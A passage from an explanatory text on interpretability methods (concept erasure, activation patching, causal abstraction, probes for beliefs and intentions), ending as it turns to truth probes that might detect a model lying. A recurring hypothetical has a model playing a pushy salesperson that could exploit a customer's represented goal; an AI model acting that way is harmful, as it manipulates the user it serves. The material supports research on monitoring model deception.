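L_BERT is the loss on BERT's original tasks. L_concept is the loss of a probe that detects the concept. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss and BERT's weights to increase it, with λ controlling how strongly BERT's weights are pushed to do so. L_control is the loss on predicting a related concept, such as race, that the copy should retain. Feder and colleagues then compare a classifier built on the original BERT with one built on the altered copy. For each text, they sum the absolute differences between the two classifiers'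 probabilities for each class, then average these sums over all texts.

The control concept addresses the problem of correlated features, at least for the ones that researchers think to include. INLP has no control concept, and Feder and colleagues report that it tends to overestimate effects as a result. They also built datasets in which the true effect can be measured. In one, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has a counterpart about Dan, so researchers can measure how the classifier's answers change with the gender in the text and compare that change with the estimate.

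Elazar and colleagues object that retraining changes the model they want to study. A difference between the two classifiers could come from removing the concept or from anything else that changed during the extra training. Adversarial training also doesn't reliably remove information. Ravichander and colleagues found that new probes recovered the letter it was supposed to have removed from their network. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a classifier start using a property it hadn't used before. CausaLM is therefore better suited to estimating how a concept affects a kind of classifier than to showing what one finished model uses.

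### Removing the salesperson's role

In the vacuum-cleaner experiment, researchers could use LEACE to erase the difference between the salesperson and the adviser. They would need the balanced prompts. Otherwise, LEACE would also erase differences in tone and vocabulary. They would also have to erase the role at every layer and position. If they erased it at only one layer, just before the reply, later layers could recover it from the prompt's tokens, which stay in the conversation.

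They should also say in advance what they expect to change. If the model uses the role, then after the removal it should stop steering hesitant customers towards a purchase but still give the correct length of the cord. If its answers about the cord get worse too, the removal has damaged something else.

It is harder to say how the model should reply once the speaker's role is removed, because LEACE gives the salesperson and the adviser the same average representation, which may not correspond to any speaker. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for medical symptoms, which can be absent, and not for concepts such as gender and occupation, where removing one value doesn't leave a natural neutral state. A speaker's role is more like an occupation than a symptom. Replacing the salesperson's role with the adviser's avoids this difficulty, because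 ordinary adviser prompts show how the model should then reply.

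## Swapping a representation to test what it causes

Researchers who replace a property in a representation with another value can predict which new output should follow, whereas deleting the property lets them predict little more than that the model will get worse at whatever depends on it. For example, if a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", deleting the subject's number should bring the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" closer together, but many other kinds of damage would do the same. Changing the number to singular should make "is" more probable than "are" in sentence after sentence, which general damage is unlikely to do.

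### Editing activations with a probe

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct a recurrent language model's record of grammatical number. The model often chose the wrong verb form when other words came between the subject and the verb. Probes had shown that in these sentences the number was already harder to read at the subject, so the researchers intervened there:

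1. They stopped the model just after it had read the subject.
2. They used a probe to predict from the activations whether the main verb would be singular or plural.
3. They computed the error E between this prediction and the correct number, and moved the activations h a small step in the direction that reduces the error: h′ = h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h.
4. They let the model read the rest of the sentence from the edited activations.

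In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the original model slightly preferred "suggest", and the edited one preferred "suggests". Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The gains are only three of 41 ordinary sentences and 18 of 369 nonsense ones. The edit also made grammatical number easier to read at later words, even in parts of the network that the researchers had not edited, so the model carried the correction forward.

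This result is evidence that the probes had found something the model uses. The evidence would have been stronger if the researchers had also pushed the activations towards the wrong number and seen accuracy fall. The method is not a practical way to improve a model, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied the idea to sentence structure. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", where BERT fills in the hidden word. The word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. The researchers trained probes to predict either the distance between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree or each word's depth in it. They then adjusted BERT's vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output fitted one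 of the two readings, and passed the new vectors through the remaining layers.

Edits made with a three-layer distance probe shifted BERT's predictions in the right direction. When the researchers edited any of BERT's layers from 4 to 21, the plural reading raised the probability of plural verbs more than the singular reading did. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well. Probes read sentence structure accurately from a version of BERT trained to answer questions, but editing the representation of that structure had no consistent effect on the model's answers to questions such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope".

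The distance probes with several layers worked better than the linear one, which is evidence against always preferring the simplest probe. The edits moved BERT's own predictions towards the intended verb, which we wouldn't expect if gradient descent had merely exploited quirks of a complicated probe. That concern applies more to the negative results, since an edit can change a probe's output while missing the features the model uses. Tucker and colleagues therefore say their results suggest, but don't prove, that the question-answering model doesn't use sentence structure.

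### How much of an effect passes through a component

Researchers can also swap activations without training a probe, by running the model on two prompts and copying one component's activations from one run into the other. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues took their version of this method from medical statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, the mediator might be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between words.

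Their case study was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. Let y be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", and let z be the mediator's activations. There are three effects:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with z from the nurse run) / y(nurse) − 1

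indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from the man run) / y(nurse) − 1

In the table, the values of y for the unmodified runs come from the paper, and those for the mixed runs are invented.

| Prompt | Mediator's activations from | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 0.14 | – |
| Man | Man | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| Man | Nurse | 11.9 | Direct: 84 |
| Nurse | Man | 0.70 | Indirect: 4 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 88, while the total effect is 92.6. The sum would equal the total only if switching the mediator changed y by the same amount in both prompts. Here it changes y by 1.2 in the "man" prompt and by 0.56 in the "nurse" prompt.

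In GPT-2 small, the average total effect over 2,873 prompts about professions was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a randomly initialised copy, so nearly all of the effect came from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. In a separate test of which person a pronoun refers to, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as swapping all 144.

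Neurons also had much larger effects together than separately. When Vig and colleagues changed one neuron at a time and added up the indirect effects, the sum was 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons at once. A small effect from a single neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron has a small role.

Mediation analysis identifies which components pass on a difference between two prompts, but not which aspect of that difference they carry. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, since only "nurse" names a job, and the copied activations may carry that difference too. To find out what a component represents, researchers need to test a more specific prediction.

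### Checking a hypothesised algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, get such predictions from an explicit algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and that the activations at some location L hold S. The test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but replace S with its value for (4, 5, 6). The result is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
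2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with those from its run on (4, 5, 6).
3. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

If the network did not use L, the output would stay at 6. If L held the sum of all three numbers and determined the output, the result would be 15. The hypothesis requires the two outputs to match for every pair of inputs. If they do, and the algorithm's other internal values pass the same test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of these interventions.

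Geiger and colleagues also describe a network for which probing gives the wrong answer. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and only the middle unit is connected to the output. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but the network never uses that unit, so replacing its value with the one from the run on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6.

A realistic test used BERT and a recurrent network, both trained on a logically difficult kind of natural language inference. The models compared pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88.5% of the test pairs correctly and the recurrent network 46.3%. The hypothesised algorithm finds how each phrase in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations into an answer.

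The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model had classified correctly and tried all million ordered pairs at each location they considered. They didn't expect every swap to work, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the answer. For nearly all of the algorithm's internal values, they found sets of a significant size in BERT and much smaller ones in the recurrent network. An earlier study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), made about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT and found four large subsets of the data on which BERT behaved like a simpler algorithm.

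This is evidence of only partial agreement. The researchers chose the best location and the best subset after seeing the results, and a set could include many pairs for which the algorithm predicted no change. They also tested each internal value with its own simplified algorithm, not all together. But the swaps were far more discriminating than probes. They had the predicted effect at only a few of the locations the researchers considered, while probes could read the relation between the two object phrases at nearly all of them. Measuring selectivity didn't change the result for probes.

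### When a swap works through an unused route

A successful swap shows that changing some activations is enough to change the output in the predicted way, but not that the model normally uses those activations to produce its output. The swap puts the network in a state that combines parts of two runs, and perhaps no ordinary input would produce such a state.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Researchers often swap only a single direction in the activations, because they expect a layer to hold many properties at once. For a direction v of length one, they copy the component along v from run A into run B:

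h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Suppose a network takes a number x, computes the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry also holds x but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

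Copying the value along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher would expect this result if v carried x to the output, but the third entry does that, and the swap left it unchanged. The runs differ along v only because of the first entry, which is disconnected from the output. Copying that difference raised the dormant second entry to 2, a value it never has in ordinary use.

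The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 (a block of non-linear units) lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

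Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the signal using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping it changes the output as desired. They applied the method to the hidden units of that MLP layer and to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means the model favours the wrong name.

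| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, the direction had a considerable effect, but most of it disappeared without the part that cannot influence the output. Swapping the entire layer even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect, so it is a much better candidate for what the model uses. (No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected from later layers, so there the researchers removed the part that the three most important name-copying heads do not read.)

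The test sentences had new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The result depends on the layer's shape, which is common in transformers. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space can't affect the model's output. A search can combine a direction from these dimensions with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

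The table could also mean that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the swap changed only one. The researchers think this unlikely, since similar directions should exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components, but they can't rule it out. They also admit that in the three-entry network, what counts as dormant depends on the choice of coordinates. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking directions with evidence other than their effect on the output.

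A swap may also leave the output unchanged even when the model uses the representation, because the model may store the same information in a second place or other components may compensate for the change.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

One simple way to look for an algorithm's internal values is along a direction in a layer's activations. Researchers could instead use a more complicated map φ that converts the activations into new coordinates without losing information, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any such map, this method can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task.

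The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer gives each input a different vector. Nikolaou and colleagues' result suggests that the second assumption is reasonable for transformers. The theorem also assumes that each possible output has some vector at each layer that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.

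In rough outline, since each input has its own vector, φ can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would compute for it, and put the results in separate coordinates. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that usually belongs to no ordinary input. The map can convert this combination into any unused vector, including one from which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The swap then succeeds, but φ has carried out the algorithm's computation. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about a perfect probe also relies on every input having its own vector.

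This problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm records the order of the names, then picks the one that completes the sentence. A non-linear map made swaps succeed 100% of the time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map made swaps succeed nearly every time throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

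More flexible maps also removed differences that researchers had taken as findings. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network uses the hypothesised values only early on. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex map succeeded over 80% of the time.

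A further test showed that these successes were not a real discovery. The non-linear map for the language model failed when the test sentences used none of the names from the training sentences. It had evidently learned something about particular names, much as a large probe can memorise a tag for each word. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

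### What limits to put on the map

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the map, most often by requiring it to be linear. In the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, as one would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But the linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with probes.

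The linear assumption has some evidence behind it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, however, which weakens this evidence. Linearity also does not by itself prevent misleading results, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was linear.

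Two papers from 2026 make the conditions more explicit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* accepts that several maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm. Its definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map cannot magnify a very faint signal. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions need not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's values. A stricter definition gives each value its own block of the network's variables. This alone would not exclude Sutter and colleagues' maps, which also use separate blocks after changing the coordinates.

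No rule about the form of the map seems to be enough by itself to justify a particular swap, so several checks are needed. The map should be simple, work on inputs unlike those used to find it, and fail on an untrained copy of the network. The effect should also remain after any part that later layers can't read is removed.

### Swapping the salesperson's role

A simple hypothesis is that the vacuum-cleaner model represents the speaker's aim separately from the customer's concern and uses both to choose a reply. To test this, researchers could take two conversations in which the customers have different concerns, one with a salesperson and one with an adviser, and copy the representation of the salesperson's aim into the adviser's conversation.

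| Adviser's customer | Salesperson's customer | Predicted reply after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is too expensive | Worries about noise | Offers instalments |
| Worries about noise | Thinks it is too expensive | Talks about suction |
| Asks how long the cord is | Thinks it is too expensive | Gives the length, as before |

If the swap had copied the salesperson's planned reply instead of the aim, the reply to the customer who found the cleaner too expensive would be about suction. If it had copied only a pushy style, the reply would sound more enthusiastic but would not offer instalments. If a single direction passed all three tests and the reverse swap from adviser to salesperson, that would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of the speaker's aim to choose what to say.

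The researchers would still need to try new prompts and an untrained copy of the model, and to check that the edited activations resemble those from ordinary conversations. Even then, the result would not show whether the representation affects anything when the prompt gives the speaker no aim, because every prompt in the experiment gives one.

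## Whose beliefs and intentions a language model represents

A successful swap can show that a model uses a representation of a belief or an aim, but not whose belief or aim it is. It might belong to a person in the text, such as a character in a story or a customer asking a question. It might also belong to the simulated speaker, which is the author or character whose words the model is predicting, or to the model itself.

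The beliefs of a character, the beliefs of the person it is talking to, and any beliefs of the model itself can all differ. Suppose a model writes the replies of a salesperson who, according to the prompt, sincerely believes that a vacuum cleaner's ionizer relieves asthma. The customer writes that ionizers make asthma worse. When people ask the same model about ionizers without giving it a role, it answers that they make no difference, however the question is worded. If the model has its own belief about ionizers, this answer is the best clue to it. But even then, the model is writing as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. Intentions can differ in the same way. The customer wants to breathe easily and the salesperson wants a sale, while the model may have no aim concerning vacuum cleaners.

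A probe can distinguish the beliefs of the model and of each speaker only if its training examples include cases where those beliefs differ. If everyone in the training conversations is right about ionizers, for example, the same labels fit the customer, the salesperson and the model, and researchers can't tell whose belief the probe detects.

### Andreas's two claims

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models represent the people behind the text. The paper makes two claims:

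- **C1:** While predicting the next word, models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- **C2:** These representations causally affect what the model predicts, so they relate to the generated text as an agent's mental state relates to what the agent says.

The argument starts from a simple picture of how people write. An author has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

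(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from the distribution". The training data contain only U, but a model that could estimate B, D and I would predict U better. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with this belief would think.

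Andreas describes a belief as a part of an agent's state that has high mutual information with what the agent has observed. This requirement is weak by itself, because Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that any representation that differs for every text would meet it. Andreas's case therefore depends mostly on C2.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas illustrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type-A authors believe one set of statements, type-B authors believe a different set, and type-O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article has a single author and consists of statements that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, with no information about who wrote each article.

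Most of the articles that the network then generated kept to one point of view, with 31% fitting a type-A author and 33% a type-B author. The remaining 36% fitted only a type-O author. If the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, a network that picked each statement at random from either set would stay within one set for a whole article only one time in 512. So the network must have kept track of the kind of author it was imitating.

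To test C1, Andreas trained a linear probe on the network's representation of the fifth token. It identified the author's type in 98% of new articles, which may be the best accuracy possible. If each token is a whole statement and the sets are again equal and separate, a type-O author's first five statements all come from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, which makes the article look like one by a type-A or type-B author. Since type-O authors write a third of the articles, even an ideal guesser would be wrong 1/48 of the time, for an accuracy of 97.9%.

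The probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents authors than it seems. In this world, an author's type is defined only by which sets the statements come from, so a representation of the author would be hard to distinguish from a tally of the statements so far.

To test C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to its average state for type-A articles. The network then produced type-A statements 89% of the time and type-O statements the rest of the time. The representation of the author's type therefore affects what the network writes.

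Andreas then argues that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent, because it doesn't express any coherent belief about the toy world from one article to the next. It is not a type-A agent, although it acts like one when it has the right hidden state. Andreas extends this to language models trained on the writing of people who disagree with each other. There is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to encode a belief about any statement, because the beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in context.

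### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews are a natural case of the same kind, since reviewers contradict each other but each usually has a consistent attitude. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. They used its units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 92.3% with one unit alone and 92.9% with all of them.

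They also fixed this unit's value while the model wrote new reviews. A positive value produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and a negative one produced complaints about wasted money. The control was imperfect, since one review written with the negative value began "Great little item" before it turned to the item's faults.

Andreas interprets the unit as a representation of the reviewer's intention to express an attitude. Results in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) suggest that it represents more local sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest added a single word to the end of short film reviews and classified the reviews using the model's final state. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 72.2% when the word was "Terrible", and to 52.2% when it was "Wonderful". On reviews about ten times as long, one word made little difference, but ten words reduced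 accuracy to between 50% and 53%. One stray word at the end doesn't usually reverse a reviewer's attitude, so the final state seems to depend too much on the latest words. This test used all the units, not just the sentiment unit, but Radford and colleagues had described that unit as an estimate of the review's local sentiment.

Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the classifier did as well without the sentiment neuron (91.9%), and that 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the neuron alone. Information about sentiment is therefore spread across the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites this as evidence that removing the neuron barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, so their experiment doesn't test whether the language model needs it to write reviews.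 The evidence for C2 is that fixing this one neuron's value is enough to shift what the model writes.

### Beakers and game rooms

For beliefs, Andreas relies on *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which studied BART and T5. Both models have an encoder that reads a whole text and a decoder that writes the continuation. Li, Nye and Andreas trained them further on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts describe seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld texts describe the rooms and objects in a text-based game, followed by a player's actions.

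They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to recover the situation at the end of the text. For each beaker, the probe received only the vectors for the beaker's initial description. The encoder reads in both directions, so these vectors can reflect instructions that come later. The table shows the percentage of beakers, or of game objects and pairs of objects, for which the probe got every fact right.

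| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a randomly initialised model | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probe on T5 got the whole situation right much less often, for 14.3% of the Alchemy texts and 53.8% of the TextWorld texts.

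The Alchemy result is weaker than the table suggests. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, point out that 62.7% of the beakers were in their initial state when the probe was tested. Another 24.9% had been emptied, which can often be inferred from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker." Only the remaining 12.4% clearly required the model to combine the initial description with later changes. The probe was right on 3.1% of these and 86.8% of the rest. TextWorld has a similar problem, because many of its facts, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom, are the same in every game and don't need to be tracked.

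Li and colleagues also edited the representations, using a swap like those in the previous section. They wrote two texts about the same seven beakers, one ending with an instruction that empties beaker 1 and the other with one that empties beaker 2. They encoded both, then replaced the vectors for beaker 2 in the first encoding with those from the second. No actual text had produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. A model that uses these representations should then avoid draining, pouring from or mixing either one.

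| Encoding | Instructions consistent with both beakers being empty, BART (%) | The same, T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beaker 1 emptied | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Beaker 2 emptied | 16.1 | 29.1 |
| Combined | 57.7 | 75.4 |

The edit had a large effect in the predicted direction, which supports C2. Andreas (2022) overstates this effect by saying that the models never generated instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty. After the edit, 35.2% of BART's instructions and 15.5% of T5's were still inconsistent with beaker 2 being empty. Emptying a beaker is also one of Kim and Schuster's easy cases, so the experiment shows that the models use the information that a beaker has been emptied, but not that they can follow a series of changes.

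Kim and Schuster later tested models on objects moving between numbered boxes, and only the GPT-3.5 models, which had code in their training data, could track changes without extra training. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found the ability in much smaller models when it tested them on natural stories instead of boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used probes to look in CodeLlama-13B for a running record of what each box held. At the last token of a question about one box, linear probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for which box held each object mentioned in the text were less than 30% accurate. The model seems to collect the facts about a box when asked about it, without keeping an up-to-date record of every box, though a linear probe could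 miss a record in some other form.

None of these experiments can show whose beliefs the model represents. Nobody in the Alchemy texts is wrong about a beaker, so the same labels describe the beakers, what the author believes about them, and what any attentive reader would believe. TextWorld comes slightly closer to testing belief, because a fact counts as unknown until the player has seen enough to settle it, but the player and the reader know the same things.

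### What a character believes

Stories about mistaken characters allow a better test. In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers trained one set of linear probes to predict whether a statement about the milk is true in the story, and another to predict whether it matches what Noor believes.

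| Milk named in the statement | Noor sees the swap | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Almond | No | Yes | No |
| Oat | Yes | No | No |
| Oat | No | No | Yes |

The experiments covered 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes for the truth reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest model and close to 100% on larger ones, often from the first layers. Probes for the character's belief did badly in the early layers and better in the middle ones. Their best accuracy was around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Further training as a chat assistant raised that accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models.

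Belief is harder for a linear probe to predict than truth, for a reason that has little to do with minds. A statement's truth depends only on which milk it names, while whether Noor believes it depends on an exclusive-or of the milk and what she saw, which a linear probe can't compute from the two facts separately. If all four kinds of case are equally common, a linear probe's success on Noor's belief is evidence that the model has already combined the two facts. The lower scores for belief are therefore more informative than the nearly perfect scores for truth.

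*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), a fuller version of the study, added a control with shuffled labels, on which the probes scored at chance. This rules out little if the test stories were not in the probes' training data. The probes also kept most of their accuracy when retrained on only the few directions along which the activations vary most, which is better evidence against memorisation.

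They also changed the wording of the prompts in four ways:

- Adding ten random tokens before the statement made it harder to decode the character's belief.
- So did adding an irrelevant statement from another story.
- Specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story should have helped, but accuracy was generally lower.
- Stating the character's initial belief raised accuracy.

Probes for what is true in the story stayed accurate throughout, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. A person who understood the story would still know what Noor believes after reading some random words, so these results are evidence against the model having a stable representation of her belief.

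To test whether such representations affect answers, Bortoletto and colleagues computed a vector, the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect beliefs, and added it to the activations while the model answered questions. Llama-2-13B-chat then answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when they didn't on 91% of stories, up from 47%. The researchers suggest that the vector isolates the direction for taking another agent's perspective, but it could also favour correct answers in general. It improved every model's answers about stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, as this simpler explanation would predict.

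Both papers describe the probes for what is true in the story as showing the model's own beliefs, or beliefs of "self". The labels don't justify this, because they record that the pitcher in the story contains almond milk, and a model can represent this without believing that the pitcher exists. The experiment does separate a character's belief from the facts of the story. If the same activations encode both that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk and that it actually doesn't, then Noor's belief and the fact in the story can't both be the model's own beliefs about the pitcher, unless the model contradicts itself.

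### What a user wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied the intentions of people who write to a model. In each message, a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition for the achievement or criticism. An opening clause conveys which they want, and the final part of the message is the same in both cases. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish and tested each probe on phrasings not in its training data. On these, a classifier that only counts words scored 48%, while a linear probe on the activations scored 100% in all six models.

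The replies were less reliable. When the person wanted only recognition, three of the models gave only that in 57% to 65% of cases and added unrequested feedback in the rest. The other three gave only recognition in 82% to 93% of cases. Kwon then shifted the activations of the three weaker models along a direction related to the probe's, which raised their scores to between 85% and 98%. In Qwen2.5-3B, a shift at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, had hardly any effect, but the same kind of shift at layer 28 raised the score to 100%.

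It is less clear that the shift made the models act on the user's intention. It also reduced feedback for people who had explicitly requested it, from 77% to 7% of replies in one model and from 68% to 42% in another, which looks more like a general suppression of feedback. Kwon replies that the shift's direction is almost perpendicular to one that separates replies with and without feedback, but admits that this second direction is a noisy estimate. For a different pair of intentions, wanting support and wanting a solution, the probe could tell the two apart, but shifting the activations along its direction did no better than some random shifts.

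The probe results are more reliable than the steering results, and they show that a model can encode what a user wants while its reply serves some other purpose. In the vacuum-cleaner case, a language model might clearly represent that the customer wants to spend less and use this to sell her the expensive vacuum cleaner. It would then be using her goal as information for the salesperson.

### From representing an agent to being one

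Andreas accepts a modest version of the claim that a model is an agent if it represents an agent's beliefs and aims and these shape what it writes. When models simulate goal-directed behaviour, he argues, they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as software that plans a robot's movements or maps its surroundings. If a state reflects the evidence in the prompt and guides the output as a belief would, it may not matter much whether we call it a belief or a simulation of one. On this view, a model playing the salesperson aims to make a sale for as long as it plays the part.

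People often represent other people's aims without sharing them. A novelist writing a murderer's confession has to keep track of what the murderer wants, and this affects what the novelist writes, but the novelist doesn't want anyone dead. C2 would be true of the novelist too, so it can't distinguish having an aim from portraying someone who has it.

The comparison may not hold for a language model, though. We can separate the novelist from the murderer because the novelist has other aims, such as finishing the book, which show up outside the confession. A language model may have no such aims. In that case, either the simulated speaker is the only agent or there is no agent. The experiments in this section don't show which is true, because they examine states produced by a particular text and don't test whether anything persists when the text changes.

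Andreas denies that the toy network is an agent because it is incoherent from one article to the next, but this incoherence also depends on how people use the network. If someone permanently fixed its initial state at the type-A average, the network would be much more consistent. Developers do something comparable when they train a model to answer as one assistant in nearly every conversation. The argument from incoherence is therefore strong for a model that has only learned to predict text by many authors, but weaker for a chat assistant. Still, consistency isn't enough to make a network an agent. The fixed network would still only list type-A statements, and nothing about it would suggest that it was trying to achieve anything.

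Better evidence of the model's own belief would have to appear across roles. In the asthma example, researchers could have the model write as a salesperson, a doctor and a character in a novel, each with a different view of ionizers. If its writing in all three roles kept drifting towards the claim that ionizers make no difference, this would point to a source other than the roles. Researchers would still have to rule out that the drift occurs only because this claim is the most common one in the training text.

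## Whether probes for truth find a model's beliefs

If a probe can separate true statements from false ones using only a model's activations, the probe's output might show what the model believes. This would be useful because the probe doesn't rely on what the model writes. For example, a model playing a salesperson might write that ionizers relieve asthma while the probe classifies the claim as false.

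Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs to track truth to predict text well. For example, the text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe this as an old misconception, while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about the other planets. A model could track truth and still write falsehoods, because it commits to one word at a time. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", there are few true ways to finish the sentence.

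### A probe trained on labelled statements

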